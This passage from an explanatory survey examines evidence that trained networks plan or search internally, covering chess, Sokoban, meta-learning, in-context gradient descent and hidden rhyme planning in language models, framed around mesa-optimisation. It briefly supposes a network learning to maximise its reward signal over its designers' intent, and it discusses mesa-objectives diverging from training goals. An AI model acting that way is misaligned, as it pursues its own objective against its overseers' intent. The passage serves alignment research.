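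In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook then moves to h4, giving checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, where nothing will happen until White's next turn. Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on the original position and on a slightly altered one in which the knight move was weaker. Then they repeated the original run, but replaced the activity for one square in one layer with activity from the altered run.

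In the tenth layer, replacing the activity for the square of the player's move after next, such as h4, was enough on average to cut the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the effect of replacing the activity for one other square in each puzzle, the most influential of the 61 that had no special role. That effect was on average less than a third as large, measured in log odds.

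They also found a component that passes information from the square of the later move to the square of the present one. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, greatly reduced the probability of the right move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the player's following move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

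These results show that Leela looks ahead, meaning that it represents a future move and uses that to choose its present one. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play, which internal search would require.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, selected 609 positions with two good lines, where Leela gave the first move of each a probability of about one half. Disrupting the activity for a later square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other. This is expected if the network judges each move partly by what would follow it, and it is the best evidence so far that Leela compares lines. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both sides' moves, though they were weak by then. He says he cannot tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated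 pattern matching.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network. They broke its activity down into features, each responding to some pattern on the board, such as an enemy knight or the squares a rook defends. They then compared the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves in a position. On average, only 7% of the combined features were common to both moves. Features that supported one move also affected each other much more than they affected those supporting the other.

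Leela's network assesses alternative moves largely separately and in parallel. Some of this separation is built in, because the network's last stage calculates each move's score from the squares where the move starts and ends. Image classifiers also score every option, so scoring alone does not make this a search. The case for calling it a search is stronger for Leela because in some positions its scores depend on what would happen later in the game.

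### Right moves that the network rejects

Even when Leela looks ahead successfully, it does not always play the move it has found. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's final stage to the activity after each layer to see which move it would have chosen had it stopped there. Early layers tended to favour simple captures, and later ones favoured checks. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some layer but not in the final output.

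Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 such positions and repeated the tests for look-ahead on them. The results were similar to those for puzzles Leela solves. Leela's probability for the winning move still depended on the later move, and a probe could identify that later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of these positions, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead, as its last layers seemed to favour safer moves.

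To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues altered the activity in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, it solved 71.7% of the 8,648 positions. This is good evidence that caution had overridden the winning moves, but the percentage may overstate how many the network had already worked out. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved about a third of those whose answer had never ranked first at any layer. Puzzles reward bold moves, so a general push towards attack would help even where the network had computed nothing useful.

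In 97% of these positions, the network rated its chances of winning higher after the winning move than after the move it chose. It would have needed further runs to produce those ratings, so they were not available when it picked the move. Still, a system that searched for the moves it rated highest would not choose this way. In Leela, look-ahead influences the decision, but learned caution can outweigh it.

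### What became of the chess forecast

The 2019 forecast was partly right. Leela's policy network plays strong chess in a single forward pass, and it has learned to look several moves ahead and probably to weigh some alternatives. This is much more limited than a chess program's tree search, which would need far more computation than one pass allows.

Neither of these networks learned chess from reward alone, so this was not quite the test Hubinger and colleagues described. Leela's policy network learns to predict how often an external tree search will explore each move, and Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from Stockfish, which also searches. Both were trained on the results of looking ahead, so it is less surprising that they should look ahead too. But the training data did not include the steps of these searches, so training still had to find some way to reproduce the results.

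Imitation does not explain the cautious moves. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's search on the 8,648 positions, it spent 93% of its effort on the winning move on average. A network that had imitated the search perfectly would have played that move. The caution was probably a tendency that worked well in ordinary games and carried over to unusual positions where it did harm.

The Sokoban network is therefore better evidence that training can produce planning without an example to copy. It learned from rewards alone to extend, compare and abandon plans.

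### How researchers choose what to study

These studies establish that some trained networks contain planning mechanisms, and the interventions show that these mechanisms affect what the networks do. The studies do not show how often training produces such mechanisms, because the researchers picked cases where they expected to find them. Taufeeque and colleagues chose Sokoban because earlier work agreed that this kind of network plans in that game. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles, discarded those that a weaker network could solve or that Leela could not, and kept about 22,500, or 2.5%. That is a sensible way to search for look-ahead, but it provides little evidence about how Leela plays in ordinary positions.

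The games also favour planning, because their rules are exact, the whole board is visible, and one careless move can lose the game. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. To estimate how common internal search is, researchers would need to examine networks trained for many purposes, chosen without regard to whether planning would help.

A collection of positive cases cannot show that capable agents must search. The image-processing network that solved 96% of Sokoban puzzles lacked the main agent's repeated computation, but it is a doubtful counterexample because Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network of that type too. A convincing counterexample would need a full account of how a capable network works, because researchers who fail to find search might just have looked in the wrong place.

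The closest thing to such an account is work by Nikankin and others (2025), who found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general method. Sandmann and colleagues contrast their own results with this work. Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs, may be a similar case. Jenner and colleagues mention networks that trained on lists of Othello moves and learned to model the current board position. This requires no look-ahead, because each move flips discs along straight lines by a fixed rule.

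The arithmetic result also counts against a simple version of the compression argument. If training strongly favoured compact methods, the model should have learned to add with carries. If training can produce a collection of heuristics for arithmetic instead, it could do the same on tasks where the compact method is a search.

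## Experiments on networks that learn to learn

Some networks get better at a task while doing it, even though their weights (parameters) stay fixed. Training has given them a learning procedure that runs in their internal activity. This is internal optimisation in the broad sense, with reward or accuracy as the objective, but it need not be internal search. For example, someone guessing how heavy parcels are can use the error in each guess to improve the next, without comparing any plans.

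### Learned reinforcement learning

Two groups produced this effect in 2016 by training recurrent networks with reinforcement learning. Their set-ups were much alike:

1. The researchers draw a task at random from a family of related tasks, such as a row of slot machines with different hidden chances of paying out.
2. The network plays for a fixed number of turns. On each turn it receives its last action and the resulting reward as inputs, and it keeps its internal state from one turn to the next.
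3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all the turns.
4. The researchers wipe the internal state and draw a new task.

A network that always picks the same machine won't do well here, because the good machine is different each time. To earn much, the network must try several machines and then favour the ones that pay.

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) compared a network with the Gittins index, a method that mathematicians designed for this problem. With ten machines and 100 turns, the network earned 83.5 points on average, the Gittins index 82.8 and random choice 49.9. With 50 machines and 500 turns, the network earned 439 points and the Gittins index 464. The same kind of network matched the Gittins index when the researchers trained it to imitate that method. So the network could hold a better procedure than the one reinforcement learning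 had found, which is an example of the reachability problem in practice. In a maze task, the network took 52 steps on average to reach a hidden target on its first visit and 39 on its second, though it sometimes forgot where the target was.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, froze their network's weights after training and gave it new tasks. When choosing between two slot machines, the network beat two standard methods but not the Gittins index. When they withheld the reward input, it did no better than chance.

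In a harder test, one of ten machines gave 5 points and the other nine gave 1. An eleventh machine gave at most 1 point, but the amount revealed which machine gave 5. A random first pick among the ten averaged 1.4 points, while the eleventh machine averaged only 0.55. The network played the eleventh machine first and the 5-point machine on the remaining four turns. It could have done this without foresight, because the eleventh machine had the same role in every game, so a fixed rule of playing it first and then the machine it indicated would have worked.

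The learned procedures suited the tasks the networks had trained on. Networks trained on pairs of slot machines whose chances of paying out added up to 100% did better on such pairs than a network trained on pairs with unrelated chances, but worse on the unrelated pairs. When the chances shifted during a game, a network gave more weight to recent results if the shifts came quickly.

Wang and colleagues also tested their network on a version of the two-stage task that Daw and colleagues had given to people. The network's choices showed the pattern that neuroscientists usually attribute to planning, although the training algorithm did no planning. Wang and colleagues suspected that the network was not looking ahead, because a learner without a world model can produce the same pattern if it represents its situation suitably.

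They listed three ingredients: reinforcement learning applied to a recurrent network, a series of related tasks, and inputs that include the last action and reward. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, argued that similar conditions hold in the brain and are "sufficient" for dopamine-driven learning to create a second learning algorithm in the activity of the prefrontal cortex.

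"Sufficient" is too strong if it means that training will always succeed. In one of the 2016 experiments, the network had to learn which of two unfamiliar pictures earned a reward. Successful networks chose correctly from the second trial onwards, but only 43% of training runs reached that level, even with the best settings.

### The dispute over Botvinick's account

Matt Botvinick, who worked on this research and was then DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, described the result in an interview as a second learning algorithm emerging "out of thin air". The 2020 LessWrong post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* summarised the interview, and some readers took it as evidence that mesa-optimisation is likely and hard to avoid.

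Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result followed from basic theory. An agent that cannot see which machine pays best has to base its choices on what has happened so far. He thought this was no more remarkable than a network playing the video game Pong by looking at where the ball is. He accepted that one could call the result a separate learning algorithm, but thought it provided roughly no evidence that the weights encoded a search. Hubinger agreed that the post was not really evidence about mesa-optimisation, because it contained no evidence about the networks' internal structure.

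Improvement with frozen weights reveals little about mechanism, because a very simple rule can produce it. Suppose one slot machine pays out 75% of the time and another 25%, and a player stays after a win and switches after a loss. The first choice is a guess, so it wins half the time. From the second turn on, the player chooses the better machine 75% of the time and wins 62.5% of the time, while remembering only the last choice and its result.

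One commenter suggested that the picture-choosing network might follow a rule of this kind. Another replied that, in later studies, such networks tracked the same quantities as an ideal learner, which would require a running record of each machine's results. That is good evidence against the simplest rules. But keeping such a record does not require searching through plans, even if the network then picks the machine with the best record.

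*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) supports Shah's theoretical point. It describes the learned procedure as approximating the best possible policy for an agent unsure which task it faces, provided that the network is flexible enough and training finds the best solution. The post's author answered that experienced researchers had still found the result surprising. Their surprise may be evidence about how easily training finds such procedures, but not about what the procedures are.

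Hubinger argued that training can change the weights only after the network has acted, so if acting well requires learning from what has just happened, the network must do that learning itself. Another researcher objected that training could, in principle, change the weights after every turn. He thought it more likely that the learning happens inside the network because small weight changes are a clumsy way to record a few wins and losses, whereas a recurrent network can record them in its activity in any form.

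A version of the strongest claim is therefore nearly true for tasks like these. Any agent that does well must adapt to what it has observed, much as it must have memory under Nayebi's theorem. But such adaptation is internal optimisation only in a very broad sense, and the requirement does not extend to internal search.

### Mesa-search and mesa-control

Demski, responding to the same post, applied his distinction between selection and control to learned optimisers. A mesa-searcher chooses by comparing candidates, while a mesa-controller steers towards a goal without comparing them and might be as simple as a thermostat. Demski thought learned reinforcement learning was a significant counterexample to the idea that mesa-controllers are less dangerous because they don't have to work out a strategy from a world model. His reason was that a learner can adapt to new situations and behave in ways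 nobody anticipated. If he is right, a penalty on computation would be a poor safeguard, because a controller does no computation-heavy search for the penalty to discourage.

He also doubted that there was a sharp line between having a good model and having a learning algorithm. If rain always lasts exactly two days, a network that forecasts the weather can just learn that fact. If rain becomes more likely to continue the longer it has lasted, the network's forecasts will improve as a wet spell goes on, which already looks a little like learning. If the patterns keep changing, the network needs something close to a general method for finding patterns. One commenter compared the difference to that between warm and hot water.

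Demski concluded that the experiments provided only a little evidence that mesa-optimisation was common, but thinking them through still made him expect misaligned inner objectives to be a frequent problem. He changed his mind mainly because of the argument that more capable systems will move further along this range, and the slot-machine results do not test that argument.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

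Language models can similarly learn from a few worked examples in a prompt, often handling the next case correctly with no change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that the network runs gradient descent on a small model of the examples during its forward pass.

The simplest case is a model with one weight, w, which predicts y as w × x. For examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, the least-squares error is

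L(w) = ½ Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ)²

where Σ means the sum over all the examples. The slope of this error is Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. Gradient descent moves w against the slope by a step factor η, so

change in w = η Σ (yᵢ − w xᵢ) xᵢ

For a new input x, the prediction therefore changes by

η Σ (yᵢ − w xᵢ) xᵢ x

An attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, can calculate exactly this sum. Each example token supplies a "key" and a "value", and the token for the new input supplies a "query". In linear attention, a simplified form, the layer multiplies each key by the query and then by the corresponding value, and adds up the results. If the key is xᵢ, the query is x, and the value is η (yᵢ − w xᵢ), the layer's output is the change in the prediction after one step of gradient descent, and the layer doesn't have to represent w explicitly to calculate it.

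Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the starting weight is 0, η is 0.1 and the new input is 3. The first example contributes 0.1 × 2 × 1 × 3 = 0.6 and the second contributes 0.1 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 2.4, so the prediction rises from 0 to 3, which is the prediction for a weight of 1.0. The layer also subtracts the new predictions from the examples' answers, leaving errors of 1 and 2. A second layer repeats the calculation on those errors and adds 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5 to the prediction.

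| | Implied weight | Error left on (1, 2) | Error left on (2, 4) | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| After one layer | 1.0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After two layers | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

The true rule is y = 2x, so the right answer is 6. Each further layer would halve the remaining error.

This construction proves only that a layer can do gradient descent. To test whether training produces such a layer, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new problems, each with ten examples of a random linear rule. The trained layer's predictions almost exactly matched those of a layer they had built by hand to take one gradient step. After a simple rescaling, the two layers' weights matched too, and a layer with the average of both sets of weights worked just as well.

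The two layers also failed in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. The worked example shows why larger inputs would cause errors. With the examples (3, 6) and (6, 12), the same step factor moves the weight from 0 to 9, far past the correct value of 2. Failing in the same way is good evidence that the layers use the same method, since many different methods could give the right answers on familiar problems.

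Such a simple layer had few alternatives, however. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for linear problems like these, one gradient step is the best that one layer of linear attention can do. Deeper networks outperformed plain gradient descent, and their behaviour fitted a variant that also transforms the inputs at each layer. A single layer of standard attention could not match gradient descent, and larger networks with standard attention resembled it less closely than the linear ones did.

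These networks had trained on ready-made pairs of inputs and answers. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, instead trained transformers only to predict the next element of a sequence, which is closer to how language models train. A sequence such as 1, 2, 4 contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), but the network has to assemble them itself. The trained networks did something like this in the first attention layer, after which a probe could recover the previous element almost perfectly from the activity for the current one. The later layers then behaved like a gradient-based learner working on such pairs, with the total squared error on the sequence so far as its objective. Von Oswald and colleagues call this learner a mesa-optimiser.

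### Whether language models do the same

The 2022 paper acknowledged that gradient descent on linear models could not reasonably explain everything large transformers learn from a prompt. Its experiments used small networks and simple problems. A language model may also need to learn little from the examples in its prompt. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in 2020 that when GPT-3 is shown a few sums, it recognises the task as arithmetic, which it can already do to some extent, rather than learning arithmetic from the examples.

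In *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested the idea on LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta trained on ordinary text. They compared putting examples in the model's prompt with training it on those examples by gradient descent, and found that the two changed its outputs in different ways. They also pointed out that a language model's answers often depend on the order of the examples. In the worked example above, swapping the two pairs changes nothing, because the layer adds up their contributions.

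These results count against the simple claim that in-context learning in language models is gradient descent. They are weaker evidence against the claim that some layers run a similar procedure on an inner model that researchers have not identified. The second claim is also harder to test, because a mismatch with one form of gradient descent leaves many other forms to test.

By 2025 some researchers were deliberately building optimisation procedures into networks. *MesaNet*, by von Oswald and others, describes language models of about a billion parameters with a layer that solves a least-squares problem over the text so far. They predicted text better than earlier recurrent models. This suggests that optimising over the context is useful for language, but because people designed the layer, it is not evidence that training produces one in an ordinary transformer. The development of learned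 reinforcement learning is easier to trace. The 2026 survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* places it on the path to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. The survey notes that one can still separate an inner and an outer stage of learning in theory, although there is only one network. How large language models learn in context remains unsettled.

### What the inner learner is trying to reduce

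Even the clearest of these cases fits the 2019 definition awkwardly. Gradient descent improves a single candidate step by step rather than listing alternatives, though Hubinger and colleagues count it as an optimiser when it trains a network. The layer in the worked example also calculates only the direction that reduces the error L(w), not the error itself, so the objective is implicit in the form of the calculation.

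The inner learner's objective can still differ from the training objective. Training rewards accurate prediction of the next element, while the inner learner reduces its error on the earlier ones. If the rule changed after the first two examples, so that the right answer for 3 became 9, the learner's prediction would still move towards 6. This small gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective would produce a bad prediction. A perfect version of this learner would fit its examples exactly and have no error left to reduce. Influencing what anyone wrote next would not further its objective, and it would start afresh with the next sequence.

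The slot-machine networks come closer to having a goal in the world, because they use what they learn to choose actions. Their reward is also one of their inputs, so a network could learn to increase that number instead of doing what its designers intended. In these tasks the two were the same, so the experiments can't distinguish between them.

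## Hidden planning and written reasoning in language models

Language models are the most general AI systems in use, so they provide the most direct test of whether capable agents must search internally. A language model could compare options within a single forward pass, where the comparison is hidden from readers. It could also write the options down and reread them, which allows a much longer search.

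### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence of hidden planning comes from a rhyming couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have written this line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

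To find out, Lindsey and colleagues trained a more readable network to imitate parts of the original. Many of its 30 million features respond to a single recognisable concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model more likely to end the line with "habit". When the researchers suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green" at the line break, the model became likely to end with "green". The same change at any other token had no effect.

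The "rabbit" features also influenced the words in between. They activated features for comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like". When the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. One line about a peaceful night became "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

This is good evidence of look-ahead. It also hints at search, because two candidates were active at once, but a search would have to score the candidates and use the scores to choose between them. Someone who hears "salt and" may think of both "pepper" and "vinegar" without comparing them. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as existence proofs. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try.

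### Why a readable future is not a plan

Many other studies train probes to read upcoming text from a model's activity. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) say a model plans a paragraph if information about the paragraph can be decoded before the model writes it. From a Llama model with three billion parameters, they recovered about as much about the next paragraph as could be learned from its first five tokens. In Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters, they found little sign of the next paragraph's topic until the break between paragraphs, so they judged the model relatively short-sighted.

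Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that decoding future text does not establish planning. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict many steps ahead, but it needs no plan. They set two conditions for hidden planning:

- **Forward planning:** the model has an internal representation of a future word or concept, and this representation causes the model to produce it later.
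- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write words that prepare for it.

They illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so this would be forward planning without backward planning.

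Researchers can test both conditions only by intervening on the model's activity. Meeting both shows that a model looks ahead, but not that it searches internally, because it could hold a single target and write towards it without comparing alternatives.

Stories provide another example of how decoding can mislead. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four open models write 2,000 stories. Another model divided the stories into 23,355 events and labelled each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the world of the story. Probes predicted the labels of at least the next four events better than guessing from the labels' overall frequencies. But the text so far also contains clues, as when a quarrel makes a later reconciliation more likely. Against predictors that used only the text, the probes had a clear advantage only for the next event.

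Jung and colleagues then tried to change the stories with a probe. In the model OLMo, adding the activity pattern associated with social events raised the share of such events by up to 26 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by up to 33. The same method failed in a Gemma model, although the probes had worked well there. The researchers also point out that one finished story cannot show how a model represents the other ways the story might have continued.

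### An article that depends on the next word

Hanna and Ameisen tested their conditions on five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. One task was to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word the model has not written yet.

All the models did well when the right article was "a", but that is the more common article in English, so a model could get it right by defaulting to it. The two smallest models wrote "a" every time. Only the largest was right in more than 80% of the cases that required "an". The smaller models did not fail simply because they lacked the answer, since in a similar task some could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

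In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article "an". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. In examples that a model got wrong, multiplying these features' activity by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with four and eight billion parameters, which seem to have the beginnings of the mechanism.

When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so that the "accountant" features could act only directly, their effect on "an" became much weaker. Most of it must therefore pass through other features, including some that promote the articles themselves. The simpler explanation, that the "accountant" features push directly towards both "an" and "accountant", can't account for most of the effect. The indirect route is backward planning, though only one word ahead. The description also fits "bookkeeper", which would need "a",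 but the experiment did not test whether the model had compared the two words.

### Conflicting results on rhymes

Couplets require planning over a longer stretch, and the Qwen models planned much less when writing them. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 opening lines, and the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. It generally began the second line with little planning. Near the end, features that detect when a line is about to finish led it to retrieve the required sound from the first line.

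The researchers then changed the features for that sound at the end of the first line. In the larger models, the couplet ended with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of each second line and had the model supply it again while they still imposed the new rhyme. The new rhyme came up as often after the original wording as after the wording the model had written under the intervention, so the model had apparently not chosen its earlier words to prepare for the new rhyme. There were exceptions in short phrases such as "in the night", where a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote the phrase.

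Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and called hidden planning "a universal mechanism". They calculated the average difference in a model's activity between lines that end in one sound and lines that end in another, then added that difference at a single token near the end of a couplet's first line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", one model normally wrote a line ending in "sing". When they added the difference for "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

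To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model complete what remained. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under the intervention led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one, so the intended rhyme did affect the words before it.

A difference between the two tests explains some of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept imposing the new rhyme while the model chose the last word, and this strong cue could hide a modest effect of the wording. Maar and colleagues removed the cue, but beating chance in their test is a low standard, since a phrase like "bathed in a golden" is enough to suggest "light". Both groups found that planning becomes stronger in larger models, so the contrast between "universal" and "little" overstates their disagreement.

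*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme, on average eight tokens ahead. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, though they tested only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, it had almost no effect, but replacing the activity at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme. These two models had information about the rhyme at the line break but did not use it, so finding such information with a probe is not reliable evidence of planning.

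Changing the activity at that last word is weaker evidence of planning because it may only change what the model has to rhyme with. If the activity for "wing" becomes like that for "night", the model will rhyme with "night" even if it doesn't look for a rhyme until the end of the next line. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model by changing the activity at this word, but changes at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Their findings about position therefore agree with Ma and Rui's, and their test of the wording is the better evidence for planning in the other models.

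In very small models, the choice seems to come later still. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) studied models with one and two billion parameters. In one poem, an intervention raised the probability of the word "around" from almost nothing to 46%, but only at the last token before the rhyming word. Jacopin added in a revised version that the same intervention had no effect at the line break. A choice made just before the rhyming word is too late to shape the earlier words in the line.

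### How far ahead models look

Some tasks require more look-ahead than rhyming. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small language models on several tasks. They measured the mutual information between a model's activity before it wrote anything and its later choices, meaning how much knowing the activity reduces uncertainty about the choices.

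On sentences from an artificial grammar, where nearby tokens largely determine the next one, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its starting level within ten tokens. In another task, the model read a list of connections between numbered points and wrote a route from start to goal. On short routes with two intermediate points, the early activity contained more information about the second point than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, as people often do. A model that predicts one token at a time can therefore look ahead when the task requires it.

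Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, asked whether models that write out their reasoning have already worked out the answer. They trained probes on 12 tasks, including Parity, in which the model has to say whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. A model trained on these tasks counted through the sequence in writing. A probe for the final answer was still at chance (51%) after the second-to-last digit and reached 97% after the last.

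On general knowledge questions, a probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning. But these predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough impression and that the model plans precisely only a short way ahead.

The evidence from Parity is stronger against hidden calculation than against hidden planning, because counting digits involves no choice between courses of action and so requires little planning. It does show that the written steps are not a report on an answer the network has already found.

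### Whether models weigh alternatives

The path-finding experiment by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues comes closest to a test of internal search. Each puzzle had two correct routes and a decoy that shared no points with either. For the puzzles a model solved, the researchers measured how much information its early activity shared with the correct route it did not take. This was 7.6 times as much as it shared with the decoy on short routes, but only 1.45 times as much on long routes.

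The models thus kept some information about an alternative, but this does not show that they compared the two routes. A network might identify all the points that connect the start to the goal, including those on both routes, and then follow the most strongly active connection. Researchers could test for comparison by changing the network's activity to make one route look worse and seeing whether the network switches to the other, much as Cruz did with pairs of chess lines.

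Ordinary training also seems to leave useful look-ahead undeveloped. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small Sudoku. The first empty cell in a row could take a 1 or a 3, but a later cell can take only a 3, so the first must be a 1. A model that fills in cells from left to right must choose the first number before it writes the later one.

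Researchers at Apple trained models to compute several steps ahead internally before writing some tokens. Accuracy on full-sized Sudoku puzzles rose from 12.5% to 35.5%. It stayed at 12.5% when a model was given extra blank tokens to compute with but no training in look-ahead. The researchers designed the look-ahead, so the result doesn't show that training produces it unprompted. But it suggests that a network can fail to learn look-ahead on its own even when it would help.

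| | Models | Best evidence of planning | Evidence that the model compared alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | A planned rhyme changes the line before it | Two candidate words active at once |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen-3 models | A planned noun changes the article; little backward planning in couplets | Not tested |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | An imposed rhyme changes the words before it | Not tested |
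| Ma and Rui | Three families, up to 70 billion parameters | Only Gemma 3 27B uses the rhyme stored at the line break | Not tested |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | Small models trained for each task | Early activity reveals later steps of a route | Information about an unused route, with no intervention |
| Xu and colleagues | Two Qwen models | Precise answers readable only near the end of the reasoning | Not tested |
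| Jung and colleagues | Four open models | Probes beat text-only predictors for the next event | Not tested |

None of these studies establishes that a language model internally scores several options and picks the best. The couplets also count against a strong version of the claim that capable agents inevitably optimise internally, since a model can rhyme more often than not with little planning. But the models studied are smaller or older than the strongest models of late 2026, and several of the studies found that planning increases with model size.

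Hanna and Ameisen suspect that reinforcement learning may also encourage hidden planning. In pretraining, if a model would have written "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies the correct "an", so the mistake doesn't carry forward. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistake, so failing to plan can harm everything it writes afterwards.

### Search written out as text

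Reinforcement learning has already produced a more visible kind of search. Developers give a model problems with checkable answers, such as sums or programming tasks. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program checks the answer. Training then makes the kinds of text that led to correct answers more likely, without anyone having to specify how the model should reason.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied this process with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. There are up to 9,216 ways to combine four numbers in sequence, many of them equivalent, and no obvious rule leads straight to the answer.

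The researchers looked for four habits in the models' writing:

- checking a result
- backtracking from an approach that has failed
- setting a subgoal
- working backwards from the target

Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two models of about the same size, received identical training. Both began with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only about 30%. Before this training, Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama did.

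To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on examples that contained them. Llama then matched Qwen after the same reinforcement learning. Examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked just as well. Examples padded to the same length with meaningless tokens did not help, and accuracy stayed at about 30% to 35%.

When Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. Late in its training, Qwen largely stopped commenting on its attempts and tried one combination after another until it reached the target. This is very close to the 2019 definition of search, because the model generates candidates, compares them with an explicit target and stops at one that meets it. The same procedure would also work for a different target, which is the flexibility Wentworth emphasised.

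Reinforcement learning amplified search habits that one model already had, and it achieved much less in the model that mostly lacked them. Gandhi and colleagues also gave Llama these habits by training it further on mathematical web text that they had selected and adapted to emphasise them. Language models can learn the basics of search from what people write about their own searches, whereas evolution had no such examples. The experiment covers only two small models and one puzzle, but it fits the theory that varied training spreads a useful habit once a model has it.

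### How systematic written search is

Newer work classifies the steps of written reasoning more strictly. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) counts a step as backtracking only if the model abandons a failed line of reasoning and tries another, not if it just moves on to the next calculation. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) distinguishes reasoning forwards from known facts, reasoning backwards from the goal, and returning to correct an earlier path. Such labels can identify the parts of a search but not whether it makes progress, because a model could backtrack repeatedly and reach the same dead end each time.

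*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) describes three ways that written search can be unsystematic. A model may make a move that the problem doesn't allow, explore states that neither lead to the goal nor rule out a dead end, or misjudge its current position. The paper argues that this wandering makes performance fall exponentially as problems get harder, and that the weakness may not be visible on easier ones.

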